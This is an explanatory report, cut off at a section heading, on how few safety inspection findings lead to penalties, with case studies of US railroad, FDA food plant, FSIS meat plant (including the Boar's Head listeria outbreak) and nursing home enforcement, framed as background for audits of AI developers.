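# How many safety audit findings lead to enforcement, why the rest do not, and what this means for audits of AI developers

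## The stages from a finding to a penalty, and how losses are counted

A safety inspection checks whether an organisation follows the safety rules that apply to it. Government inspectors do this in food plants, nursing homes, mines and factories, and on railways. In other fields an independent auditor does it. The auditor is a private body from outside the organisation, though the organisation often chooses and pays it. When inspectors find a broken rule, they record it, and the record can lead to a fine, an order to stop work or a court case.

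Most safety audit findings do not lead to a penalty. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Fiscal Year 2025 Enforcement Report* (2026), inspectors on American railroads proposed a fine for about one in forty of the breaches they recorded in the year to September 2025. Companies corrected many of the others without a fine, and some remain uncorrected. Lawmakers have begun to require audits of artificial intelligence (AI) as well, including audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (each law sets its own threshold). What these audits achieve will depend partly on what happens after the auditor records a finding.

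### From observation to follow-up inspection

A finding is a written record by an inspector or auditor that an organisation has not met a safety rule or commitment. Between the breach and the end of the matter there are usually nine steps:

1. An inspector observes a condition or an act that breaks a rule.
2. The inspector writes it down. Only now is there a finding.
3. In many systems the inspector gives the finding a severity grade, a class of seriousness that often decides what may follow.
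4. The inspector or the agency decides what to do. Advisory action is a letter or meeting that asks for correction but does not compel it. Enforcement action is a binding measure such as a fine, an order, a suspension or a court case. The freedom to choose between them, or to do nothing, is discretion.
5. The agency issues the sanction.
6. The organisation appeals, or bargains for a settlement.
7. It pays the fine or obeys the order.
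8. It takes corrective action, which means removing the violation and its cause.
9. An inspector comes back for a follow-up inspection, or re-inspection, to check that the violation has gone.

The order of these stages can vary. For breaches of several of California's own railroad rules, the railroad first gets a period to correct the problem, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Annual Railroad Safety Report to the California State Legislature* (2025). An inspector then returns, and a senior official can issue a citation with a fine only if the breach is still there.

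Attrition is the loss of findings after they are recorded and before they lead to a penalty, a re-inspection or a confirmed correction. A finding that does not lead to a penalty may still lead to a correction, so there are three outcomes to distinguish: the agency penalises the organisation, the organisation corrects the violation without a penalty, or neither happens. Some regulators, for example in aviation, aim for the second outcome on principle.

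GAO's *Railroad Safety* (1991), a study by the audit office that serves the US Congress, describes a railroad yard where all three outcomes occurred. In October 1986 a federal inspector listed 216 track defects in the yard and proposed a fine for the railroad's failure to inspect its own track properly. In November about 100 of the same defects were still there, and the inspector recommended penalties for 10 of them. The railroad had apparently repaired about 116 defects without being fined for them, and about 90 had led to neither a repair nor a recommended penalty. More than half of the findings had probably led to a repair, but only the second visit showed this. Someone who saw only the penalty count would conclude that 95% had come to nothing.

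### The arithmetic, worked on US railroads

The share of findings that reach a penalty is the product of the shares that pass each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here p₁ is the share of all findings that pass the first stage after recording, p₂ is the share of those that also pass the second, and so on to the last stage, k. Moderate losses compound, so if each of five stages passes 80% of the findings that reach it, P is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. P also cannot exceed its smallest factor, so one very selective stage keeps it low even if nearly all findings pass the others. The same formula works for correction if the penalty stages are replaced with the share of findings that are re-inspected and the share of those found to be fixed.

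Enforcement on US railroads is very selective at an early stage. The federal agency has over 300 inspectors, who work with about 200 state inspectors. They list each breach as a "defect" on an inspection report and give the report to the railroad. The agency regards this listing as a warning in itself. If an inspector thinks a fine is the best way to get compliance, they also write a violation report recommending a civil penalty (a fine that needs no criminal trial).

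The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, describes how a railroad safety violation leads to a fine. Inspectors deciding whether to recommend a fine consider how serious the condition is, the danger it poses in the circumstances, any harm already done, the railroad's general compliance and recent record, and whether another remedy would work better. A specialist in the district office then checks the violation report against national policy. Lawyers in the agency's Office of the Chief Counsel check that it is legally sound and send the railroad a demand letter. The railroad has 60 days to pay, reply informally or ask for a hearing, and if it does none of these, it loses the right to contest the fine. After a hearing, it can appeal to the head of the agency. If it still does not pay, the Attorney General can sue.

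These totals come from the two latest annual reports, the one for 2025 and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Fiscal Year 2024 Enforcement Report* (2025). The fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection reports | 65,294 | 70,646 |
| Defects | 267,856 | 269,141 |
| Defects recommended for a penalty | 8,330 | 6,761 |
| Share of defects | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Violations in penalty demands | 4,621 | 4,977 |
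| Violation reports that lawyers declined | 19 | 75 |
| Final penalties | $16.9 million | $21.1 million |

In 2025, p₁ was 2.5%. The lawyers sent out 4,005 cases, each built on one violation report, and declined 75 reports, so about 98% of the reports they dealt with went forward. Multiplying the two rates still gives about 2.5%. That figure would have risen by about 0.05 percentage points if the lawyers had declined nothing, but it would have doubled if inspectors had recommended twice as many penalties.

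After the demand letter, the losses come more from reduced penalties than from dropped cases. In the cases it closed in 2025, the agency had first demanded $30.6 million. It dropped $1.9 million, generally because of legal defences that came up in negotiation, and settled for $21.1 million, or 69% of the original demand. In one case against Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, the agency first demanded $19,600, then decided that the correct figure was $9,500 and accepted $6,100.

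The share was also low in the 1980s. GAO found that inspectors recommended penalties for 17,700 of about 390,000 defects in 1989, or 4.5%, up from 2.9% in 1985. Despite this rise, GAO concluded that the programme was not effective in securing compliance, because defects had grown by about a third over the same years and the same kinds kept recurring at the same railroads.

In 2025, no one recommended a penalty for 262,380 defects. The agency says that railroads correct violations daily because inspectors cite them, and that it settles no penalty case until the railroad has corrected the underlying condition, but it publishes no count of repairs. Under the eCFR rules on remedial action, a railroad must report a repair only if the inspector has told it both that a penalty recommendation is coming and that a report is due. Before a routine visit, inspectors look up earlier defects at the same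 place and pay special attention to them, but the annual totals do not show what they find. For about 97% of railroad defects, therefore, there was no penalty and the public record does not show whether the railroad corrected the defect.

### Why the percentages mislead

The 2.5% is a share of defects. Inspectors recommended at least one penalty in 3,431 of their 70,646 inspection reports, or 4.9%. All seven of the largest railroads received penalty demands in 2025, so the share for those companies is 100%. All three figures come from the same data. A comparison between two regulators means little unless both count the same thing, and defects, inspections and sites are easy to confuse in a headline.

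Sanctions do not match findings one to one either. In 2025 the agency closed a miscellaneous group of 54 cases that covered 440 violations. One hazardous-materials case with six violations ended in a single payment of $13,500. The agency also settles cases in batches, and all 27 Amtrak cases that closed that year have the same settlement date, 24 September. One violation can also count as several offences, since each day it continues is legally a separate offence.

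This may partly explain a gap in the table. Over the two years, inspectors recommended penalties for 15,091 defects, the demand letters covered 9,598 violations, and the lawyers declined only 94 reports. Some of the missing 5,500 or so defects may still be waiting, and some may have been combined into one violation. The district specialist may have stopped others, but the agency gives no numbers for that stage, so the formula lacks one of the shares it needs. With the ratio of violations in demand letters to defects recommended for penalties as a substitute, the 2025 result would be 1.8% instead of 2.5%.

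Fines are also only one kind of enforcement action, and a table of fines leaves out orders to take unsafe equipment out of service. GAO describes a railroad where inspectors kept finding large numbers of unsafe locomotives, even though the agency had assessed more than $350,000 in penalties against it over several years. In February 1990 the agency ordered 38 of the locomotives out of service until the railroad repaired them. Within weeks the railroad had revised its whole locomotive compliance programme.

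Delay also makes losses hard to count. According to GAO, cases that the agency settled in 1989 had taken 1,134 days on average: 77 for the violation report to reach the lawyers, 422 for them to review it and send it out, and 635 to reach a settlement. The annual reports still mix cases from different years. On 30 September 2025, the freight railroad BNSF settled a case numbered 2022, over two breaches of the train-horn rules, for $8,500, while the penalty cases from the February 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, were still open. Dividing a year's penalties by the same year's findings therefore compares two different sets of events. In 2025, the agency closed 5,124 violations and sent out demands for 4,977. Dividing the first number by the second gives 103%, which cannot be a pass rate.

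The sound method is to follow each of one year's findings until it closes. Outsiders cannot do this for railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration's slides, *FRA Rail Safety Data Overview*, describe the inspection data as not publicly available, unlike the railroads' accident and operating data.

Year-to-year changes need the same care. Between 2024 and 2025, recommended violations fell by 19% while final penalties rose by 25%, but this is not good evidence of a general shift toward fewer, heavier fines. Part of the rise probably comes from March 2023, when the agency doubled its penalty amounts to catch up with inflation, because cases take so long that the change is still affecting totals. Recommended violations at CSX, a large freight railroad in the eastern states, dropped from 2,193 to 518, which is more than the whole national decline. Without CSX, the national total rose slightly,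 from 6,137 to 6,243. Some published figures are also wrong. The 2024 inspection table for BNSF repeats every total for the small railroads combined, including their 14,628 inspection reports. Subtracting the other large railroads' reports from the total for all large railroads leaves about 10,500 for BNSF.

The share of defects that lead to a recommended violation can rise because inspectors record fewer defects. In figures from the California Public Utilities Commission, whose inspectors enforce the federal rules in the state, this share rose from 3.4% in 2020 to about 5% in 2022. Inspectors recommended fewer violations in 2022 (304, down from 397), but the number of federal defects had halved, to 6,006. In the year to June 2025 the share was 7.8%, with 1,320 recommendations from 16,831 defects. Under the state's own rules, inspectors recorded 6,162 defects from 2017 to 2022 and recommended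 only two violations, both in 2017. Some of these rules allow time for correction, so the low number may reflect prompt repair, but the table has no column for repairs.

Totals also count minor and serious violations alike. The Federal Railroad Administration describes civil penalties as reserved for severe noncompliance, and a 2.5% share could be right if inspectors followed that policy perfectly. Nobody can check, because the totals don't record severity. The limited evidence suggests that inspectors' judgement is uneven. GAO found that in 1988 inspectors in one region cited railroads 312 times for inadequate track inspection records and filed no violation reports, while inspectors in another region found the same fault 433 times and filed 165 reports. On one mountain line that carried hazardous freight, inspectors found 130 cracked or broken joint bars in early 1988 and 99 in November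 1989, and recommended no penalties. Joint bars hold rail ends together, and a broken one can derail a train. A month later another inspection found 96, and the inspector recommended the maximum fine for every one, about $720,000 in all. A year after that, the lawyers had not yet reviewed the case.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Prosecutorial Discretion of Enforcement Attorneys* (2026) gives the agency's lawyers written authority to decline or dismiss a "technical" violation that raises no practical safety issue. The rule's example is a railcar left too close to a neighbouring track. That is normally dangerous, because a passing train could hit it, but not if the neighbouring track has been out of use for years behind a locked switch. The agency says the rule only records existing practice. The transport workers' union SMART-TD warned that large railroads could persuade the agency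 to dismiss real violations, and asked for a narrow definition of a technical violation and a public report of each dismissal. The locomotive engineers' union, BLET, expected confusion and uneven enforcement unless the agency defined "practical safety issue". The agency declined to define either term. It also declined to report each dismissal publicly, for lack of resources, and will report dismissals only in its annual report. The rule's example is sensible, but without the reasons for each dismissal, readers of the annual report will not be able to tell which violations were harmless and which were dismissed because a railroad's lawyers argued well.

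Finally, a rate covers only what someone wrote down. An inspector who stops listing small defects raises the share of findings that lead to penalties without fining anyone more, and a railroad that hides its accidents keeps them out of the count until inspectors find them. GAO describes one such railroad. In 1987 the agency had evidence that the railroad was deliberately not reporting employee injuries, and inspectors found 22 accidents or injuries it had failed to report. They found 61 in 1988 and 56 in 1989. Between 1985 and 1989 the railroad paid $121,900 for reporting violations from 1984 to 1987. In the first six months of 1990 inspectors found 148 more unreported accidents or injuries.

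## Food plants in the United States: warning letters, repeat findings and late follow-up

Food inspection records show how often the worst findings lead to enforcement, whereas the railroad totals do not show whether the worst defects were the ones that led to fines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates almost all American food except meat, poultry and some egg products, and it grades each inspection by severity. The inspector general of its parent department has traced what followed the inspections with the worst grade. The FDA sent a letter or held a meeting after nearly three-quarters of them, and took an enforcement action after about one in twenty.

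The FDA is responsible for more than 75,000 food facilities, including factories, packing plants and warehouses. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, it must now inspect high-risk facilities every three years and the rest every five. Its investigators generally arrive unannounced, and state inspectors do some of the inspections under contract.

### How the FDA grades an inspection

Investigators who see conditions that may break the law list them on a Form 483, which they give to the facility's managers at the end of the visit. The form records their observations, not the agency's final decision. The investigators then write a full report and propose an overall grade for the inspection.

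*Challenges Remain in FDA's Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2017), a study by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), describes the three grades the FDA gives inspections. "No action indicated" means that investigators found nothing objectionable, or nothing important enough to justify going further. "Voluntary action indicated" covers violations serious enough to record but below the threshold for regulatory action, so the FDA leaves the company to correct them. "Official action indicated" (OAI) means that significant violations warrant an advisory or enforcement action. Supervisors review the inspection report, and in serious cases they or other officials set the final grade.

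One OAI grade can rest on a single finding or on many, so percentages of OAI inspections are not comparable with the railroads' 2.5%.

### What followed the worst grade

The 2017 study covered all 1,535 food inspections, at 1,245 facilities, that received a final OAI grade from 2011 to 2015. The FDA responded to 73% with an advisory action, 4% with a court action and 1% with an administrative action, which does not require a court. It took no action on the remaining 22%, about 340 inspections, although the grade means action is warranted. HHS OIG did not count recalls that companies began themselves, so some of these companies may have dealt with the danger on their own.

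Most of the advisory actions were warning letters. The FDA sent 903 of them, held 136 regulatory meetings and sent 74 "untitled letters", which are for lesser violations. Its binding actions were 37 injunctions (court orders to stop or change a practice), 21 seizures of food and 19 administrative actions. The FDA inspected between 16,000 and 19,400 facilities a year in this period, so it took roughly one binding action for every 1,100 facilities it inspected.

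The 2011 law let the FDA order recalls, suspend a facility's registration (which stops it from distributing food) and detain suspect food more easily. In five years the agency detained food in five cases, suspended two registrations and ordered no recalls in response to an inspection. The law sets a minimum level of risk for suspensions and detentions, which partly explains why the agency rarely used these powers.

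The FDA was also slow to act. It aims to send a warning letter within four months of the end of an inspection or of a positive test sample, but it missed that target for almost half of the letters. A fifth of the letters took more than six months. Injunctions took 8.9 months on average. The agency moved much faster with its five detention orders, which took about six days each.

Advisory action often seems to have been enough. HHS OIG looked at the 766 facilities that had received an advisory action and then a follow-up inspection, and about four in five did not get a second OAI grade. Some may still have had lesser violations. The study also has no comparison group of similar plants that faced an injunction or a seizure, so it cannot show whether tougher action would have worked better.

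The other fifth, about 150 facilities, got the OAI grade again. In about three-quarters of these, investigators found the same violations as before. At one facility, rainwater leaked through the roof above the food preparation area, and cracks and holes in the walls and floor made proper cleaning impossible. Investigators also found *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can cause a fatal infection. The FDA sent a warning letter soon after the inspection. Investigators returned three times over the next two years and each time found the violations uncorrected.

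### Late follow-up inspections

A follow-up inspection is the FDA's main way of learning whether a letter has worked. HHS OIG's *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025) repeated an earlier check on follow-up, this time for 769 inspections from 2017 to 2023 classified as Official Action Indicated (OAI). It left out facilities that had closed and some 2023 cases that were too recent to judge. The FDA did not return within six months in 91% of cases.

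| Time until the follow-up inspection | 2011–2015 | 2017–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 6 months | 11% | 9% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 40% | 30% |
| More than 1 year | 31% | 52% |
| No follow-up inspection | 17% | 8% |
| OAI inspections counted | 1,497 | 769 |

The FDA limited its inspections between March 2020 and July 2021 because of the pandemic, which probably delayed many return visits. But even before then, it returned within six months in only 11% of cases. The share of facilities that waited more than a year or had no return visit rose from 48% to 60%.

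The FDA rejected the 91% figure because HHS OIG counted from the last day of the first inspection. The FDA's own directive set a goal of returning within six months after officials had finalised the OAI grade and taken any resulting action. Counted that way, the FDA said, it returned within six months in 41.1% of cases from 2021 to 2023 and within a year in 92.5%. It said later visits may happen because a company needs more time for a complicated repair or because staff have more urgent work.

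A follow-up inspection can be on time by the FDA's count, which starts at the warning letter, but late by HHS OIG's, which starts at the original inspection. In the earlier study, the average warning letter went out 4.4 months after the inspection, so a return visit six months after such a letter would be on time for the FDA and more than four months late for HHS OIG. The FDA's count is a fair measure of how well its investigators keep to their schedule. HHS OIG's is the better measure of how long a plant with serious violations can go on selling food unchecked, because the plant keeps operating while officials draft the letter. Even by its own count, the FDA missed its six-month goal in nearly three out of five cases, and it has since cancelled the directive that contained the goal.

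Some of the 91% of violations may have been corrected, since HHS OIG notes that a facility can sometimes resolve the problem in a way that makes a visit less urgent. But without a visit, the FDA relies on the company's word. At one Florida facility in 2022, investigators found *Listeria monocytogenes* for the fourth inspection in a row, because the company had never taken the steps needed to get rid of it.

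HHS OIG had already told the FDA in 2010 to act on every OAI inspection and ensure that facilities corrected the violations. By 2017 the FDA had done neither. It then agreed to four new recommendations, including timely follow-up inspections, and said it was developing a system to track each violation until it was corrected. In 2025 it agreed to four more, again including timely follow-up. The web page for HHS OIG's *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* lists the four 2025 recommendations as open and unimplemented, with the next update due on 30 January 2027.

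### Why fewer serious violations need not mean safer plants

The number of facilities with an OAI grade fell from 614 in 2004 to 56 in 2023. Late follow-up would matter less if plants had become that much cleaner.

Part of the fall comes from fewer inspections. The FDA inspected 17,032 facilities in 2004 and 10,151 in 2023. The share of inspected facilities graded OAI also fell, from 3.6% to 0.6%. At the 2004 rate, the 2023 inspections would have led to about 366 OAI grades. Fewer inspections therefore explain about 250 of the drop of 558 facilities, and the lower rate explains about 310. This split is rough because the studies defined the set of facilities differently.

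The lower rate has several possible causes besides cleaner plants. High-risk facilities made up 55% of those the FDA inspected in 2017, but an average of about 42% in 2022 and 2023. That shift lowers the rate even if no plant changes. HHS OIG also suggested that investigators may be unsure which conditions to report, and that inspection methods may not have kept up with new products and production techniques. Staffing may have mattered too, since nearly 90 investigator posts in the food programme were vacant in 2025.

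The count may also have fallen because supervisors became more reluctant to confirm OAI grades. Both studies count only final grades, so they leave out cases in which an investigator proposed an OAI grade and a supervisor lowered it. According to the FDA, a compliance officer enters the final grade only after the agency has taken its regulatory action. Nothing published shows whether supervisors became more reluctant.

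The 2011 law aimed to prevent contamination, so plants may also have become safer. Illness figures would be a better test, but both studies cite the same 2011 estimate of 48 million foodborne illnesses a year. The FDA agreed that it needs to look further into the decline.

### Meat plants and the 22,338 records

The Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) inspects meat, poultry and some egg products. Its inspectors work inside the plants, which cannot legally operate without them. Late follow-up is therefore less of a problem, because an inspector who finds a dirty machine can check it again the next day. If findings were lost mainly because nobody came back to check, meat plants should do much better.

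When inspectors find a violation, they write a noncompliance record, the FSIS term for a finding. They can also act on the spot by holding back product, rejecting equipment or stopping the line. A district office can go further by sending a notice of intended enforcement, a formal threat, by withholding the mark of inspection that meat needs for sale, or by suspending inspection, which shuts the operation down.

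FSIS's *Quarterly Enforcement Report* for October to December 2024 lists 1,922,534 checks, 22,338 noncompliance records and 75 new administrative actions, or about one action for every 298 records (0.34%). FSIS imposed no civil penalties and began no criminal cases that quarter.

The true share of findings that lead to enforcement could be higher or lower than 0.34%. The 75 actions include notices of intended enforcement, which are not binding, but exclude binding measures such as rejecting equipment and stopping lines. Some actions have nothing to do with dirty plants, because FSIS can also act on inhumane slaughter and interference with inspectors. As with railroad fines, actions do not match findings one to one, and some respond to records from earlier periods. One problem can also lead to two actions. BrucePac, a company in Oklahoma, received a notice on 5 October and a suspension on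 9 October. The actions also vary greatly in severity. For example, FSIS suspended a Wampler's Farm Sausage plant in Tennessee on 31 October but put the suspension on hold the next day.

A separate FSIS office sent 365 warning notices in the same quarter, but many went to groceries, importers and other sellers, so adding them to the 75 would mix different groups.

The number of records varies little. FSIS's *Quarterly Enforcement Report* for July to September 2024 gives 90,529 for the full fiscal year, from 7.7 million checks. Food Safety News' *USDA's meat inspections continue at brisk pace* (2025) reports 46,999 for October 2024 to March 2025, from 3.9 million checks. Plants appealed 827 of those. Officials had granted 203 appeals and denied 319, with 305 still pending. Plants won about 39% of the decided appeals, but this removed only about 0.4% of the records for that period. Appeals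 therefore explain almost none of the gap between records and enforcement actions.

An older audit by the Department of Agriculture's inspector general avoids some of the problems with a single quarter because it covers three years of inspections at pig slaughter plants, ending in 2011. Food Safety News' *Too Many Repeat Violators in Hog Slaughter, IG Report Says* reports that inspectors wrote 44,128 noncompliance records at 616 plants in that time, an average of about 72 each. FSIS suspended 28 plants, or 4.5%, and only briefly. It never withheld the mark of inspection or withdrew its inspectors from a plant.

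The auditors found that FSIS officials saw no need for stronger measures if there was no immediate risk to public health, even when the agency's computer system had linked a series of repeat violations at one plant. Violation records also had no severity grade, so a wrong date on a document counted the same as faecal matter on a carcass. The auditors concluded that the policy did not deter plants from repeating serious violations. FSIS largely agreed and promised to classify its records and take stronger action against repeat violators by January 2014.

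### The Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia

Boar's Head, a large American maker of sliced meats, ran a plant in Jarratt, Virginia, that made ham, bologna, hot dogs and liverwurst. State inspectors checked it on behalf of FSIS. They had the same training and followed the same rules as federal inspectors.

In September 2022 FSIS inspectors assessed the plant in depth and found flaking rust, leaking water lines, condensation, beetles and holes in the walls and floors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that they described "major deficiencies" that could pose an "imminent threat", told the managers to correct them, and let the plant keep operating. Food Safety News (2024) quoted a New York Times report that the Department of Agriculture took no strict measures, such as a warning letter or a suspension.

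Between 1 August 2023 and 2 August 2024, inspectors wrote 69 more noncompliance records. ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules* describes records of meat residue on walls and equipment, flies going in and out of pickle vats, black mould on a ceiling, and puddled blood in a cooler with a rancid smell.

Each record led to much the same response. The inspector told the plant's staff that they had broken a rule, the rules required the plant to restore clean conditions, and it took what officials called "corrective actions in keeping with FSIS regulations". Boar's Head said it addressed every issue immediately. An FSIS file from July 2024 shows no administrative enforcement action in the previous six months. By the plant's account, then, all 69 findings ended in a correction without a penalty.

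But the same problems kept coming back. The FSIS file lists 35 records from 1,048 checks over those six months. On nine dates, inspectors found meat residue on equipment that the plant had supposedly cleaned before the day's work. On 6 July, water was dripping from a part of the ceiling that someone had already sealed. The plant was evidently correcting each violation without fixing its cause. An inspector on site every day could confirm that a surface was clean again, but not that it would stay clean.

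FSIS's automatic alert for troubled plants did not flag the Jarratt plant. The system calculates how often each plant breaks a selected set of rules that matter most for public health. Jarratt's rate for April to June 2024 was 1.47%, below the early-warning threshold of 2.49%. Its rate for all rules over the six months was 3.34%, nearly three times the national figure of 1.2%, so the selected rules left out much of what was wrong there.

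The sanitation failures recorded at the plant were more serious than they looked because of how it controlled listeria. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) explains that makers of ready-to-eat meat can kill the bacteria after cooking, add something that slows their growth, or rely on cleaning alone. Jarratt relied on cleaning alone. In such a plant, a dirty slicer means that the only control against listeria has failed, but inspectors recorded it in the same way as at any other plant.

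FSIS began investigating a listeria outbreak on 12 July 2024 and soon traced it to Jarratt. On 25 July, health officials in Maryland confirmed listeria in an unopened package of the plant's liverwurst, and FSIS suspended the line that made it the same day. It suspended the whole plant on 29 July, after genetic tests matched the liverwurst to the outbreak. Boar's Head eventually recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat, of which about 2.6 million were recovered, according to Fortune (2025). By the end of the outbreak in November, 61 people had fallen ill in 19 states and 10 had died.

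FSIS could therefore act within hours once it had a contaminated product, but two years of records about the conditions in which listeria grows had not led to any enforcement. FSIS also tested products from Jarratt every month, the highest frequency in its programme, and never detected the problem. Across all ready-to-eat plants, 0.187% of about 15,000 samples in 2023 were positive.

In the review, FSIS called inadequate sanitation a notable contributing factor and found "a pattern of conditions" that raised the risk of contamination. It said inspectors need the training and tools to judge when many separate violations add up to a systemic failure. Inspectors now check specific listeria risks every week at every ready-to-eat plant, including leaks, condensation and positive results from the company's own tests. FSIS also promised to improve its alert system and to send supervisors back in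 person to plants where an in-depth assessment finds systemic problems. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2025) announced new alert thresholds for the 2026 fiscal year. The inspector general's audit of pig plants had led to similar promises more than ten years earlier.

Boar's Head closed the Jarratt plant in September 2024 and permanently stopped making liverwurst. FSIS lifted the suspension in July 2025, and the plant reopened on 2 February 2026, as Food Engineering's *Boar's Head Reopens Plant Connected to Listeria Outbreak* (2026) reports. Boar's Head (2026) says that it renovated the building and no longer relies on cleaning alone to control listeria. According to Food Safety Magazine, federal inspectors have replaced the state ones, with closer monitoring for the first 90 days. The switch to federal inspectors may not matter much, because the pig slaughter audit found the same trouble with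 repeat violations at federally inspected plants.

The Independent's *Boar's Head reopens Virginia deli meat plant tied to deadly listeria outbreak*, an Associated Press story, also covers the company's plant in Petersburg, Virginia. Inspectors there wrote dozens of noncompliance records between July and December 2025 for dripping condensation, meat residue and failures to follow the company's own listeria testing procedures. On 25 October an inspector noted the fifth case of the same violation in a month. The review had asked inspectors to count repeats in this way, but the story mentions no enforcement action in response.

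Natalie Dyenson, who became the company's chief food safety officer in 2025, argues that such findings matter less than they seem to. She attributes the outbreak to the liverwurst equipment and process, and says that dried residue has already been through a step that kills germs. If she is right, penalties for the 69 records might not have prevented the deaths. The contaminated product was liverwurst, which fits her explanation, but she does not address condensation or leaks, which can carry bacteria onto meat after cooking. FSIS said only that the conditions "may have contributed".

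The Justice Department was conducting its own investigation at the time of the review, according to LexBlog. FSIS released 78 more pages of records in its *Final Response for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2026), a letter of 2 July to a law firm, but did not give any outcome of that investigation. It added that some noncompliance records might still be under appeal and could change.

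## Nursing homes in the United States: temporary correction and repeated violations

Many American nursing homes, like the Boar's Head plant in Virginia, have corrected violations one at a time and then had the same problems come back. The rules on penalties make this easy, because a home that corrects a violation by a set date usually avoids the penalty. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2019), a study of how regulators handle the abuse of residents, reports that in each year from 2013 to 2017 regulators imposed a penalty for about 27% of findings of all kinds but carried one out for only about 2% of findings.

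### How the grade decides the penalty

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the two public programmes that pay for much of the country's nursing home care: Medicare, mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid, for people on low incomes. More than 15,500 homes, with about 1.4 million residents, take part and must meet federal standards. State agencies send inspectors, officially called surveyors, to each home at least once every 15 months and also investigate complaints. The inspectors give each finding a letter from A to L based on its severity and scope.

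| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal harm possible at most | A | B | C |
| No harm yet, but more than minimal harm possible | D | E | F |
| Actual harm, short of immediate jeopardy | G | H | I |
| Immediate jeopardy (serious injury or death has happened or is likely) | J | K | L |

*Nursing Homes* (2007), an earlier GAO study, lists the sanctions each letter allowed. A home with nothing worse than a C counts as compliant, and one with a D or worse can be sanctioned. For actual harm, the rules at the time called for at least one of three sanctions: a temporary manager, a stop on payments for new residents, or a fine. The fine could be $50 to $3,000 a day, or $1,000 to $10,000 for the whole episode. For immediate jeopardy, the rules called for a temporary manager, expulsion from Medicare and Medicaid, or both, and allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day.

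The state agency proposes a sanction, and a CMS regional office imposes it by sending the home a letter that sets a future date for it to take effect. If the home corrects the violation before that date, CMS withdraws the sanction. The home gets at least 15 days, or two days in cases of immediate jeopardy. It gets much longer if CMS waits until the law requires it to act, which is after three months for stopping payments and six months for expulsion. Fines, however, need no notice, and CMS can backdate them to the first day of the violation.

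### The 63 homes

GAO's 2007 study followed 63 homes in California, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas from fiscal year 2000 through 2005. GAO had picked them for their serious or lasting problems before 1999, so they do not represent nursing homes in general. Inspectors cited 47 of them a total of 444 times for findings graded G or above.

Almost half of the homes (31 of 63) moved in and out of compliance more than once, and eight did so at least seven times. After correcting its violations, a home stayed compliant for a median of 133 days, but in 28% of cases it was out of compliance again within 60 days. State officials said the improvement after a sanction might last about six months.

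One Michigan home had nine periods of noncompliance in the six years. Inspectors found badly treated pressure sores, abuse of residents, medication errors and staff with convictions for abuse. CMS fined the home in all nine periods and stopped payments for new residents in eight. The home was still open in November 2006.

Many of the 63 homes received penalties. CMS put 147 fines and 82 payment stops into effect, but the homes paid only about $1.15 million in total, or roughly $3,000 per home per year. Expulsion could have ended the cycle, but CMS used it only twice. In the three states other than Texas, it set 118 expulsion dates that the law required and carried out none of those expulsions. Officials cited a shortage of other homes nearby, the harm that moving can do to frail residents, and pressure from families. GAO looked at four of the worst homes and found between 2 and 37 others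 within ten miles of each, though it did not check whether they had free beds. CMS set six expulsion dates for one of the four, a Pennsylvania home where a resident had frozen to death in the courtyard. That home closed voluntarily in January 2004.

### The rule on immediate sanctions

CMS had tried to stop this cycle by requiring a sanction, with no chance to correct first, when inspectors cited a home for harm on successive inspections. It introduced the rule in 1998 and broadened it in January 2000. Officials called repeated harm citations of this kind a "double G", after the lowest grade for harm. In six years the 63 homes had 444 citations for harm or worse but only 69 double Gs, at 27 homes. GAO found no record of any sanction for 15 of the 69.

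Part of the gap between 444 and 69 arises because a double G takes two inspections and one inspection can produce several citations. But the rule also had exceptions that favoured the worst homes. Under one, a new citation for harm counted only if the home had returned to compliance since the last one, so a home that corrected its violations and then relapsed received an immediate sanction, while a home that never corrected them did not. One Pennsylvania home had seven inspections in nine months of 2000. Each produced at least one citation for harm, and there were 19 in all, but they led to only two double Gs. CMS officials defended the exception by saying that homes could otherwise get caught in endless double-G cycles.

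A routine inspection without a citation for harm also cleared a home's record. Inspectors following up a complaint cited a Michigan home for harm in January 2000. A routine inspection in February found no harm, so a new citation in November triggered no sanction. CMS considered this fair because routine inspections are comprehensive, but GAO replied that they can miss serious problems. In California, state inspectors handled most complaints under state law, so many of their findings never counted towards a double G.

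The sanctions were also not immediate. The rule required CMS only to send its letter at once, and a home could still avoid a payment stop by correcting the violation during the notice period. Of the payment stops that CMS carried out for double Gs, 68% began more than 30 days after the inspection. Eighteen of the 27 homes later had another double G. Small, late sanctions did not stop these homes, but GAO had no comparison group, so this does not show that sanctions cannot deter violations.

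### Fines during an appeal

A home cannot cancel a backdated fine by correcting the violation, and the share of fines against these homes that took effect rose from 32% in the late 1990s to 86% in 2003–2005. But under the law at the time, a home that appealed paid nothing until the appeal was over. In February 2003 inspectors cited a Michigan home for harm in the same area of care for the second time in less than a month. The home paid its $21,600 fine 811 days later. HHS OIG calculated in 2005 that collecting a fine took 420 days on average when a home appealed, more than twice as long as when it did not.

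The fines were also small. For violations short of immediate jeopardy, the median fine was $500 a day in 2000–2002 and $350 in 2003–2005, against a maximum of $3,000. One CMS official told GAO that the agency hesitated to go above $200 a day for fear of bankrupting homes, and that fines at that level did not make homes take notice. A home that appeals can put off paying for two years, so a small fine costs it little more than the legal work.

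GAO pointed to the federal surface mining law, which makes operators pay a fine or place the money in escrow within 30 days, even if they appeal. Pennsylvania already collected state fines from nursing homes before any appeal.

### What CMS changed and what it left alone

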